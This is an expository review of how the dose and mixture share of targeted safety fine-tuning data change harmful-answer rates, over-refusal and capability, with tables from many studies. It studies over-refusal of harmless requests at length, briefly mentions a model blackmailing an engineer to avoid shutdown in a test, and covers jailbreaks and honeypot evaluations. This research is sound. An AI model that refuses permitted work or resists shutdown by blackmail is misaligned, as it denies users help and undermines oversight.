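# Returns to Scale for Narrowly Targeted Alignment Fine-Tuning Data

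## What is scaled, and how gains and costs are measured

A language model that works well in general can still have a specific fault. It may give dangerous instructions when a request is framed as fiction, agree with users who are clearly wrong, or, in a test scenario, blackmail the engineer who is about to shut it down. Developers often respond with fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the model's training on examples they wrote or selected to change that one behaviour. Those examples are the targeted data, and the amount used is the dose. Targeted fine-tuning costs little compared with training a model from scratch, so the practical question is how much to do. The fault may mostly remain after a hundred examples, while a hundred thousand may achieve no more than ten thousand did, or may make the model refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a stuck computer process.

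### Where targeted data enters

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computation, they train a neural network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers. This training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers then train the base model to reproduce example responses. Many add preference tuning, which shifts the model towards the better response in each pair of responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

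The Allen Institute for AI has published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can check the proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The SFT set for the Instruct version, which answers without writing out a long chain of reasoning, has 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295 (about 5%) come from three safety collections. About 10% of the preference pairs are safety data, and the RL prompts have no safety category.

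*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often the 7-billion-parameter models answered unsafely at successive stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time. The rate was 8.9% after SFT of the reasoning version, which the developers then used as the starting point for the Instruct version. It was 3.0% after Instruct SFT and 3.9% in the final Instruct model. Nearly all of the drop therefore came during SFT. We can't attribute all of it to the safety examples, though, because the other 95% of the mixture was also training a model that only continued text to act as an assistant.

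Developers can also introduce targeted material before SFT through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on machine-written articles or stories instead of chats. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic using all three methods for its Claude models: documents, then chat transcripts, then RL.

### Four units of dose

Researchers state doses in examples, tokens, passes over the data, or share of the training mixture. Converting between these is harder than it looks.

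Examples differ in length. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples of about 750 tokens each. One set that Kutasov and colleagues used had roughly 10,000 transcripts totaling 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 tokens each. It therefore had about ten times as many examples as the *LIMA* set but about forty times as much text.

Extra passes over the same data are a poor substitute for new examples. Zhou and colleagues made up to 15 passes over their data, while Ettinger and colleagues stopped SFT at two to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that error on new examples of the target material rose again after a certain number of passes.

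Share causes the most trouble because no experiment can change the number of targeted examples without also changing their share of the mixture, the amount of general data, or both. Suppose 500 of a mixture's 10,000 examples are targeted, a share of 5%. Doubling the targeted examples while keeping the mixture at 10,000 means removing 500 general examples, and the share rises to 10%. Adding the 500 without removing anything raises the share to 9.5% and makes training longer. Keeping the share at 5% requires doubling the general data too, so the model trains on twice as much of everything.

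The share of general data in the training mix affects results. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that when the number of harmful prompts behind a small Brazilian Portuguese model's refusal examples rose from 50 to 465, with the general data unchanged, the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6% and refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled. Kotha and Liang kept the target data at 4 million tokens and total training at 4 billion, and mixed general web text into the fine-tuning stage, which is known as replay. This improved performance on the target material itself. In the best case, matching that performance without replay would have taken 1.87 times as much target data. Their targets were mathematics, code and instruction following in a 150-million-parameter model, so the figure may not carry over to a fault like flattery.

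### One input or all of them

In economics, returns to scale describe how output changes when every input grows by the same factor, such as when a factory doubles both its workers and its machines. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from increasing that input while holding the others fixed, and it normally shrinks as the input grows. Most experiments on targeted data measure marginal returns, because they increase the targeted data while holding the model and training method fixed.

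The distinction affects how one should read a flat curve. A common law for pretraining, which *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) sets out, predicts a model's loss (its average prediction error) from its size N and its quantity of training data D:

L(N, D) = N_c/N^α + D_c/D^β + E

E is the error that remains however large both inputs become; the other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. Hold N fixed, let D grow, and the loss stops falling at N_c/N^α + E. A larger model would have a lower stopping point. For fine-tuning, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, preferred a version that multiplies the two terms:

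L(N, D) = A · N^(−α) · D^(−β) + E

In the multiplied version, the floor doesn't change with model size, and a larger model is closer to it at any given dose. Doubling both inputs shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by a factor of 2^(α+β), against 2^β when only the data doubles. This version predicted held-out results better when the second input was model size (average error 0.0048 against 0.0079) and about equally well when it was the amount of pretraining data. The margin is modest, which leaves two possible explanations when a curve flattens for one model. The fault may be as fixed as it can be, or that model may have gained all it can from more data of this kind.

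### The response curve

With the model held fixed, both laws reduce to one shape, which *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) terms a marginal version of the scaling law. Written for a failure rate instead of a loss, it is

f(n) = f_min + A·n^(−b)

where n is the dose, f(n) is the failure rate after that dose, and f_min is the floor that the rate approaches. A sets the height of the curve above the floor, and b sets how fast that excess shrinks. With b = 0.5, four times the data halves the excess. With b = 0.25 it takes sixteen times.

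Zhang and colleagues found that the shape fitted translation and summarisation well, in models of 1 to 16 billion parameters and with doses from 8,000 to millions of examples. The exponent b varied by task and method, and was often much higher when training updated all the weights than under LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same shape to SFT mixtures, varying one domain's data while holding the others constant.

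All of these fits are to loss, however, and a failure rate can change differently. A model either complies with a harmful request or doesn't, so a steady shift in probabilities can leave the number of failures unchanged for a while and then flip many answers at once. Zhou and colleagues even found that as training went on, answers improved while prediction error on held-out text rose. The formula also breaks down at n = 0, where it gives an infinite failure rate. The rectified scaling law fixes this by adding a term for what the model had learned before fine-tuning, as *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) explains. The curve is therefore a reasonable first guess for alignment faults, but each experiment has to check whether it fits.

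A small test cannot reliably detect changes in a low failure rate. If a model fails on none of 200 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If more data cut that rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would very likely stay at or near zero. Saturation, the point beyond which more targeted data no longer changes the measured rate, can therefore mean either that the behaviour has stopped changing or that the test can no longer detect the change. Telling the two apart requires a harder test or a much larger one.

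To see how a developer might use such a curve, suppose the failure rate after training on n examples is 2% + 18%·(n/100)^(−0.5). It is 20% at 100 examples and never drops below 2%. Suppose also that over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is 1% at 100 examples and rises by one percentage point each time n doubles.

| Targeted examples (invented) | Failure rate | Over-refusal | Sum | Sum if over-refusal counts double |
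|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 1% | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| 400 | 11.0% | 3% | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| 1,600 | 6.5% | 5% | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| 6,400 | 4.3% | 7% | 11.3 | 18.3 |
| 25,600 | 3.1% | 9% | 12.1 | 21.1 |

With equal weights, the sum is lowest near 3,900 examples, where a little more data lowers the failure rate exactly as much as it raises over-refusal. If over-refusal counts double, the best dose drops to about 970. The failure rate is still falling at both points, so a developer who watched only that number would keep adding data. With equal weights, any dose from 1,600 to 12,800 examples also comes within half a point of the minimum. In this example, the choice of weights matters far more than a precise fit.

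### Side effects, and which tests reveal them

Over-refusal arises because harmful and harmless requests share words and formats. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models trained to suppress unsafe answers more strongly also tend to refuse more harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) fell from 11.5% to 2–3% in an 8-billion-parameter model, while refusal of harmless prompts in the same style rose from 20–22% to 74–84%.

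A second kind of side effect is lost capability, which researchers call the alignment tax. Ettinger and colleagues took a base mixture of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. In the Instruct trials, adding safety data lowered the average over eight tests from 29.0 to 27.0 and the coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding instruction-following data instead lowered the coding score almost as much, to 14.6, so the coding loss was not specific to safety data. A before-and-after comparison of safety data alone would not have shown this. In the matching trials for the reasoning version, safety data raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measures lost capability more directly, by modeling how prediction error on the original pretraining text rises as the fine-tuning set grows.

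The third kind is a change in a fault that nobody targeted. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, states that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. In its example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional might generalise to covering itself at the user's expense. This is a developer's working belief, stated without measurements, but it explains why testing only for the targeted fault isn't enough.

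How closely a test resembles the training data also matters. Zhou and colleagues separately assessed 20 prompts with no related training example and judged 45% of the answers excellent and 20% failures. In their main sample of 50 prompts, most of which had a related example, the figures were 50% and 12%, though both the gap and the sample are small. Kutasov and colleagues found a worse case with honeypot evaluations, which are test scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Training on similar scenarios lowered the failure rate on the honeypots but did not improve results on held-out automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes any remaining problem harder for the developer to detect.

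### How much data, and who checks it

Larger datasets are also harder to inspect carefully. Jacob Hilton's *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022) describes part of the alignment problem as one of data quality, because errors in the training data may favour a badly behaved model over a well-behaved one. Even unsubtle errors, made through ordinary carelessness by the people who write or grade the examples, could have this effect.

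Hilton argued that if alignment takes a lot of data, developers will have to delegate, and will need quality control, good training materials for the workers, and some defence against people who insert errors on purpose. If it takes little, they can scrutinise every example and perhaps even consult the public on which examples to use. At five minutes per example, one person could check LIMA's 13 safety examples in about an hour, but would need more than four working years to check the 110,295 safety prompts in the Olmo 3 Instruct mixture.

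Hilton saw reasons to expect either answer. Larger models learn more from each example, and an instruction such as "be intent aligned" carries very little information once a model can understand it. But models learn little from each RL trial, and even a very large model must need some minimum number of examples. Harder and more specialised tasks may also need more detailed guidance. He thought developers would probably compromise by using a lot of lower-quality data and a little high-quality data. One commenter hoped a few hundred hours of human feedback would be enough. Hilton replied that existing systems already used thousands, and that developers could afford over a hundred times more if they had to. Another commenter pointed out that data don't determine how a model generalises, since many different models can fit the same examples equally well. That objection seems right to me as far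 as it goes, and it is why a model trained on a small, perfect dataset would still need to be tested on examples unlike those it was trained on.

LIMA made an early case for small fine-tuning datasets. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 curated examples, with no preference tuning or RL. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and preferred them overall to those of a model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples. In a smaller model, using up to sixteen times more data from a single source did not improve graded helpfulness, but better filtering and more varied prompts did. The paper concludes that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a format, a claim it calls the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

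"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports more mixed results on narrow faults than its title suggests. Adding only 30 multi-turn dialogues raised the share of excellent conversational turns from 45.2% to 76.1%. The 13 safety examples had less effect. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst where the intent was implicit.

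Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared the LIMA set with 1,000 task-specific examples in mathematics and in multi-step question answering, and found that training on the task-specific examples worked much better. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of alignment is stylistic but doubts that reasoning is. With Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found a limit that depended on the training method. Further SFT on answers from a strong outside model made their reasoning model worse, but preference tuning on pairs of such answers and poorer ones improved it, so data that had saturated for SFT was still useful.

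## Adding more refusal examples to a fixed instruction dataset

A model trained on the LIMA set, which includes 13 safety examples, still answered four out of ten malicious prompts unsafely. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of increasing the number of such examples from a hundred to two thousand. Later researchers have reused their data and design.

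### From 100 to 2,000 examples

Bianchi and colleagues started with a fixed sample of 20,000 instructions and answers from Alpaca, a machine-generated dataset. For the targeted data, they took 2,000 questions that hired testers had written to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword the questions as instructions and write safe answers, most of them refusals, and reviewed the answers by hand. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples to the Alpaca sample and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA for four passes. They kept all the general data, so the dataset grew by at most a tenth as the safety share rose from 0.5% to 9.1%.

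Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. Average harmfulness, as scored by a model trained on human ratings, was already lower with 100 examples. The researchers judged 500 to 1,000 examples enough to reduce it substantially, and saw similar patterns in the other two models.

An average score doesn't show how many answers are still harmful. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) reran the recipe on four models and counted the harmful answers to 518 prompts. The table adds up these counts, with those for the 178 hate-speech prompts in parentheses.

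| Safety examples | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 (70) | 75 (61) | 78 (64) | 88 (71) |
| 300 | 50 (40) | 16 (12) | 15 (13) | 27 (22) |
| 500 | 27 (22) | 9 (7) | 1 (1) | 9 (7) |
| 1,000 | 14 (10) | 5 (4) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |

Ten times the data cut LLaMA 7B's harmful answers by a factor of nearly six, giving an exponent b of about 0.76 if the floor is zero. Going from 100 to 300 examples removed 38% of the harmful answers in LLaMA 7B but about 80% in LLaMA 13B and Mistral. By 1,000 examples, Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave one harmful answer each, so this test could not have detected any further improvement.

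Most of the improvement was on the hate-speech prompts. On the other 340 prompts, LLaMA 7B gave 10 harmful answers after 100 examples, 10 after 300, 5 after 500 and 4 after 1,000. A developer who tested only those 340 would have concluded that 100 examples were nearly enough. On the hate-speech prompts, the failure rate was 39% after 100 examples and kept falling, to 6% after 1,000.

All of these prompts ask for the harmful content directly. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham attacked models trained with the same recipe, and succeeded 70% of the time after 100 examples and 60% after 1,000. Judging by the percentages, they tested only about 46 prompts, too few to show that the extra data helped.

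The wording of the training prompts also affected the result. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the reworded instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). With the same number of examples, these models complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions alone or on an even mix of the two. The mix was nearly as effective as instructions alone.

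### Flat capability scores and rising over-refusal

Adding safety examples barely changed general ability. LLaMA 7B's scores on three multiple-choice tests stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the model without safety data across all six amounts of safety data. On AlpacaEval, where a second model compares written answers with a reference model's, LLaMA 7B won 30.2% of comparisons without safety examples and 33.0% with 2,000, a difference within the noise.

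Over-refusal did increase. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, a set of safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. With only 50 prompts, the true rate could be around 14 points higher or lower, but it would still be high. The multiple-choice tests could not have revealed this problem because they score the probability that a model assigns to each option and don't include written answers.

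Meta ran a similar experiment with about fifty times as much safety data. Its paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes six versions of a model, each trained on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and either 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score improved markedly and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed constant, which the paper attributes to there already being enough helpfulness data. Both scores came from Meta's reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer), so they cannot be converted into a rate of unsafe answers.

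False refusals rose with the amount of safety data here too. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, so testing only ordinary prompts would have missed nearly all of the problem.

Meta also found that models learned quickly from written demonstrations of safe answers. After collecting a few thousand, it switched to reinforcement learning from human preferences, partly because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. How much safety data is needed probably also depends on the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher share of safety data than 70-billion-parameter models to be comparably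 safe.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

The usual explanation is that the model learns to respond to words rather than intent. Suppose "kill" appears in a hundred training prompts, nearly all of which ask for help with violence. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word will fit the data almost as well as one that recognises violent intent. Another hundred similar examples will strengthen the refusals without favouring the model that recognises intent. Only prompts that use the word harmlessly, such as questions about killing weeds, would favour it, and Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their dataset had too few of these.

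Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer a more general version of this explanation. When training makes a refusal of prompt x more likely, it changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts. The effect on another prompt x′ is roughly

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs depend on the weights. If K is large for "How do I kill my neighbour?" and "How do I kill a Python process?", teaching the model to refuse the first will also make it more likely to refuse the second.

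They estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes stayed high and fairly stable throughout safety training. Standard fine-tuning was therefore not teaching the model to separate the two groups, and each further refusal example would be expected to raise refusal rates for both.

After training on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless look-alikes. In a smaller Qwen model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training.

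As a remedy, they added a training stage before the refusal training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. They report that this reduced over-refusal while preserving the safety gains. However, the look-alikes came from XSTest, which was also one of the five over-refusal benchmarks, so the other four are the fairer test.

### The wording of the refusal

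In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked whether the answers in the training data contribute to over-refusal. They split each safe answer into a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and a rationale explaining why the request is harmful. They then trained four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 to 2,048 safety examples from the Bianchi dataset, with safety answers that contained the statement alone, the rationale alone, or both.

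The table gives the share of harmless look-alikes that each model refused at the smallest and largest doses.

| Model | Statement only, 256 → 2,048 | Statement and rationale, 256 → 2,048 | Rationale only, 256 → 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 82% | 60% → 66% | 35% → 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% → 57% | 48% → 52% | 24% → 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% → 61% | 52% → 57% | 32% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% → 81% | 53% → 63% | 29% → 44% |

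Training on rationales alone gave the fewest false refusals in every model, at every number of examples tested. Nearly all the models became more cautious as the number of examples grew, but this brought little benefit. With only 256 examples, no model complied with more than 6% of the requests in either of two benchmarks of harmful prompts, so there were few measurable failures left to remove.

The rationale-only models were sometimes less safe than the others. With 512 examples, Mistral and Gemma complied with 12% and 11% of the prompts in one harmful set, but with 2,048 examples no rationale-only model exceeded 4%.

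Kim and Kim's false-refusal rates are not directly comparable with the Bianchi result, because Kim and Kim counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if it went on to help. Safety data also made up 20% to 67% of their mixture, compared with at most 9% in the earlier experiment, and a higher share can itself increase over-refusal.

Several follow-up experiments on Llama 3.1 8B support the idea that the model was reacting to surface words. The researchers blanked out one token of a prompt at a time and measured how much this changed the model's uncertainty about the start of its answer. They inspected the results for 79 harmless XSTest prompts. In the model trained on statements and rationales, the influential part was an isolated risky word in 48 cases and a meaningful part of the request in only 7. In the rationale-only model, the influential part was a meaningful part of the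 request in 78 cases.

They also trained five models in which only the answers to prompts containing one chosen word had a refusal statement. Adding statements to the "shoot" examples lowered compliance with harmless "shoot" requests from 88% to 72%, while compliance with "drug", "kill" and "steal" requests changed little or not at all. The effect was weaker for some words, such as "kill", where compliance fell from 82% to 76%, or three prompts out of 50. Compliance with "money" requests fell by at least 18 points whichever word they chose, so most of that drop did not depend on the choice of word.

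Surprisingly, false refusals increased even when the opening sentence was not a refusal. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale raised the rate from 35% to 55%, close to the 60% with ordinary refusal statements. Replacing those statements with 15 different ones lowered the rate from 60% to 45%. A fixed opening may act as a label for dangerous-looking prompts. The model could then choose the label based on a word or two, before it has to produce anything that depends on what the user wants.

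Explanations that named the requested action also worked better than generic ones, with a false-refusal rate of 25% compared with 37%. Cutting each rationale to a single sentence kept most of the benefit in all four models, so length doesn't explain the advantage of rationales.

### Over-refusal without refusal examples

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. Their own method uses no refusals. It takes harmful answers that the model itself produced after ordinary instruction tuning and trains the model away from them. In simplified form, the quantity that training minimises is

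L = L_SFT − λ·d²

L_SFT is the usual prediction error on the general examples. On the harmful examples, d is the distance between the model's predicted next token and the harmful one, with each token represented as a vector that reflects its meaning. Increasing d therefore also discourages close synonyms of the harmful token. The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes d up.

These models refused few of XSTest's harmless prompts early in training, but they refused more as training continued and their harmful answers became rarer. When the researchers plotted safety against over-refusal, their models and those trained with the Bianchi recipe fell along the same curve. The researchers concluded that refusal examples are not the reason for over-refusal.

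The experiment shows that over-refusal can arise without refusal examples, but not that the examples make no difference when they are present. With Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and Kim got false-refusal rates of 35% and 60% from the same prompts by changing only the answers, while compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6%. The two findings are consistent if the underlying cause is the similarity that Lu, Xu and colleagues measured. Training a model away from harmful answers, by whatever method, would then also affect its answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a stock opening sentence would make the effect larger. This would also explain why false refusals rose with the dose in three of the four rationale-only models.

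The penalty method appears to need far less data. With 100 harmful examples, LLaMA 7B gave 5 harmful answers to the 518 prompts, compared with 80 when trained with 100 refusals. But the researchers tuned the penalty weight λ separately for each number of examples. For this model, they used 9.0 at 100 examples and 0.83 at 1,000, so the total weight was about the same (900 and 830). They made no such adjustment for the refusals. Some of the apparent efficiency may therefore come from weighting each example more heavily, and a fair comparison would give the refusals extra weight too.

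They also tried the obvious remedy of adding harmless prompts with helpful answers. For 1,000 harmful prompts, they generated 3,335 harmless ones containing the same risky words and used another language model to write the answers. The resulting models were less safe. When the researchers raised the penalty to compensate, the models sometimes answered in languages other than English. The researchers blamed the machine-written data, but they had also added more than three harmless prompts for every harmful one and didn't test a smaller number.

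### A sweep in mixture-of-experts models

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, varied the amount of refusal data for a different kind of network. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate more often than plain versions of the same requests, which the model refuses. It trains only those experts, about 10–15% of each layer, to refuse the jailbreaks. It then adjusts the router to send jailbreak prompts to the same experts as the plain requests.

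Using 25–50% of the jailbreak examples gave results comparable to the full set in most settings, with some fluctuation for attacks that rely on persuasion. Over-refusal did not rise systematically with less data. The full set already gave perfect or nearly perfect scores on the attack in the training data, so more data had little room to improve them. The amounts of data are fractions of the number of jailbreaks that had succeeded against each model, so they can't be compared with the example counts in the other experiments.

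The variety of attacks mattered more than the amount of data. After training on one attack that scrambles the text of a request, Qwen3 30B responded harmlessly to every attack of that kind but to only 18% of persuasion attacks. Training on a mixture of three attacks raised the rate to 100% for all three.

The choice of weights to train also had a large effect on how often the model refused harmless prompts. Qwen3 originally refused 5% of those in XSTest. Training only the selected experts on one attack at a time raised this to 9–16%, and training them on the mixture raised it to 24%. Updating all the weights, again on one attack at a time, raised it to 50–97%.

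Updating all the weights also seemed to generalise much better, but a good deal of the resistance to unfamiliar attacks may have come from refusing almost anything that looked suspicious. OLMoE, a smaller model trained this way on the scrambling attack alone, resisted 98–100% of two other kinds of attack. It also refused 72% of the harmless prompts and scored about 19% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 66% after selective training.

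## Changing the share of safety data in the training mixture

Bianchi and colleagues kept the same 20,000 general examples in every mixture, so adding refusals raised both their number and their share of the training data. Either change could have caused the over-refusal. If the high share caused it, a developer can keep adding refusals as long as the other data grows in proportion.

### Three mixtures for one small model

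The most detailed case comes from *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (October 2026), in which Menezes, Cardoso and Porto describe how they taught a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. Preference tuning had failed on the first version. In one attempt, the model learned to favour the refusal in almost every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it wrote its own answers. SFT worked better. According to the first version's model card, *Manacá-1B-Instruct* (2026), it raised refusals of harmful requests from 0% to 75% and over-refusal from 2.9% to 8.8%.

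For the second version, they mixed refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests and with general instructions. In v2, they generated refusals from a larger number of harmful seed prompts without adding general data, and over-refusal nearly doubled to 50%. The paper doesn't give the earlier rate, which must have been a little over 25%. They then added general data in v3 and more helpful answers in v4, including repeated examples about people in crisis.

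| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | General share | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 | 17 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 50.2% | 14 | 8 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 | 4 |

(The paper prints 48.7% for v3, but its own counts give 50.2%.)

Restoring the general share, without removing any refusal examples, cut wrongful refusals from 17 to 8, which is unlikely to be chance. The v3 model still refused some requests it should have helped with, such as how to support a friend in crisis. The extra helpful answers brought the count down to 4, but with only 34 prompts, that drop could easily be chance.

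The researchers later tested v4 on 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. It refused 97.2% of the harmful ones and 9.2% of the harmless ones (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 14.3%). They read the six answers to harmful prompts that their software had not recognised as refusals, and only one complied with the request. These larger tests show that v4 works well, but not how much each change contributed, because the researchers ran only the small tests on v2 and v3.

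### Why number and share need separate experiments

Separating the effect of the number of refusals from the effect of their share takes four mixtures, such as these:

| | Refusals make up 50% | Refusals make up 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 refusals | 200 other examples | 50 other examples |
| 1,600 refusals | 1,600 other examples | 400 other examples |

Mixtures in the same row have the same number of refusals but different shares, and the reverse is true of mixtures in the same column.

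The Manacá runs roughly cover three of the four combinations of size and balance. The original mixture was small and balanced, v2 was large and mostly refusals, and v3 was large and balanced. Between the original mixture and v3, the number of seed prompts rose ninefold while the share of general data stayed near 50%, and over-refusal fell from just over 25% to 23.5%. This suggests that the high share of refusals caused most of the over-refusal in v2. Nobody trained a small mixture of mostly refusals, so it is unclear whether a high share does the same damage when there are few refusals.

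The four mixtures also differ in their total number of examples, which complicates the comparison. The v3 mixture was 80% larger than v2, so the model trained for longer. Experiments that hold the total constant can show whether this matters.

### A scan of the general share

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto followed up with six runs in which general data, not safety data, made up 10% to 60% of the mixture. They held the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and added general examples to reach each percentage. The example counts and refusal shares in the table below follow from those numbers. The table leaves out the run with 20% general data, for which the paper only plots the over-refusal rate.

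| General share | General examples | Refusal share | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 202 | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 780 | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 1,213 | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 1,819 | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 2,729 | 34% | 15 | 4 |

The fall from 11 wrongful refusals to 2 supports the earlier result. The researchers also report that over-refusal rises again at 60%, and they recommend a general share of about 40%, though they call this exploratory. The rise amounts to two prompts, and they trained only one model at each setting, so it could be due to chance. The v4 mixture was almost identical to the 50% mixture, yet the model trained on it wrongly refused 4 prompts instead of 2, a difference as large as the reported rise.

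The 10% run and v2 were both trained on 1,539 refusals and about 200 general examples, but the 10% run had 135 more helpful answers. It refused 11 harmless prompts, while v2 refused 17. Within the scan, it took 578 more general examples to reduce the number of refused harmless prompts by six. Well-chosen helpful answers may therefore reduce these refusals more per example than general data does, although the test is too small to settle this.

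### How much general data is enough

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that general data prevents much of the over-refusal. They built VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 questions and answers about images, to improve the safety of models that accept both images and text. LLaVA 7B answered 91.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest before this training, but only 41.6% after training on VLGuard alone. Adding 5,000 examples from the model's original training data brought the rate back to 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only Alpaca examples worked equally well.

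This general data made up over 60% of the fine-tuning mixture, though the paper calls the amount minimal and it was small compared with the original training set. About a third of VLGuard was also harmless questions with helpful answers, but these evidently did little to stop the model from refusing harmless text prompts.

The researchers also tried adding VLGuard to the full original training data, where it made up only 0.3% of the mixture. The resulting model answered 82.4% of the harmless prompts, barely more than the model trained with 5,000 general examples. It was no less safe, complying with 4% of XSTest's harmful prompts compared with the other model's 6%. The share of safety data was not the only difference, since one procedure adjusted a finished model and the other repeated a stage of its training. Still, the first few thousand general examples seem to have provided nearly all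 of the benefit.

Adding general data can also weaken the safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports an experiment that updated all the model's weights using 4,000 safety examples and between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. Larger amounts of general data better preserved general ability but reduced the gain in safety.

A high share of general data does not always prevent over-refusal either. The largest Bianchi mixture was 91% general data, but the model trained on it was still overcautious, perhaps because few of the general examples resembled harmful requests.

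### Replacing refusals with harmless look-alikes

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while keeping the mixture's size fixed. The researchers took a Llama 3.1 model they had already trained on Alpaca and fine-tuned it on 2,400 examples: harmful prompts with safe answers, harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, or half of each. The table shows their average results on six tests of harmful prompts and five of harmless ones.

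| 2,400 training examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful prompts | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| All harmless look-alikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |

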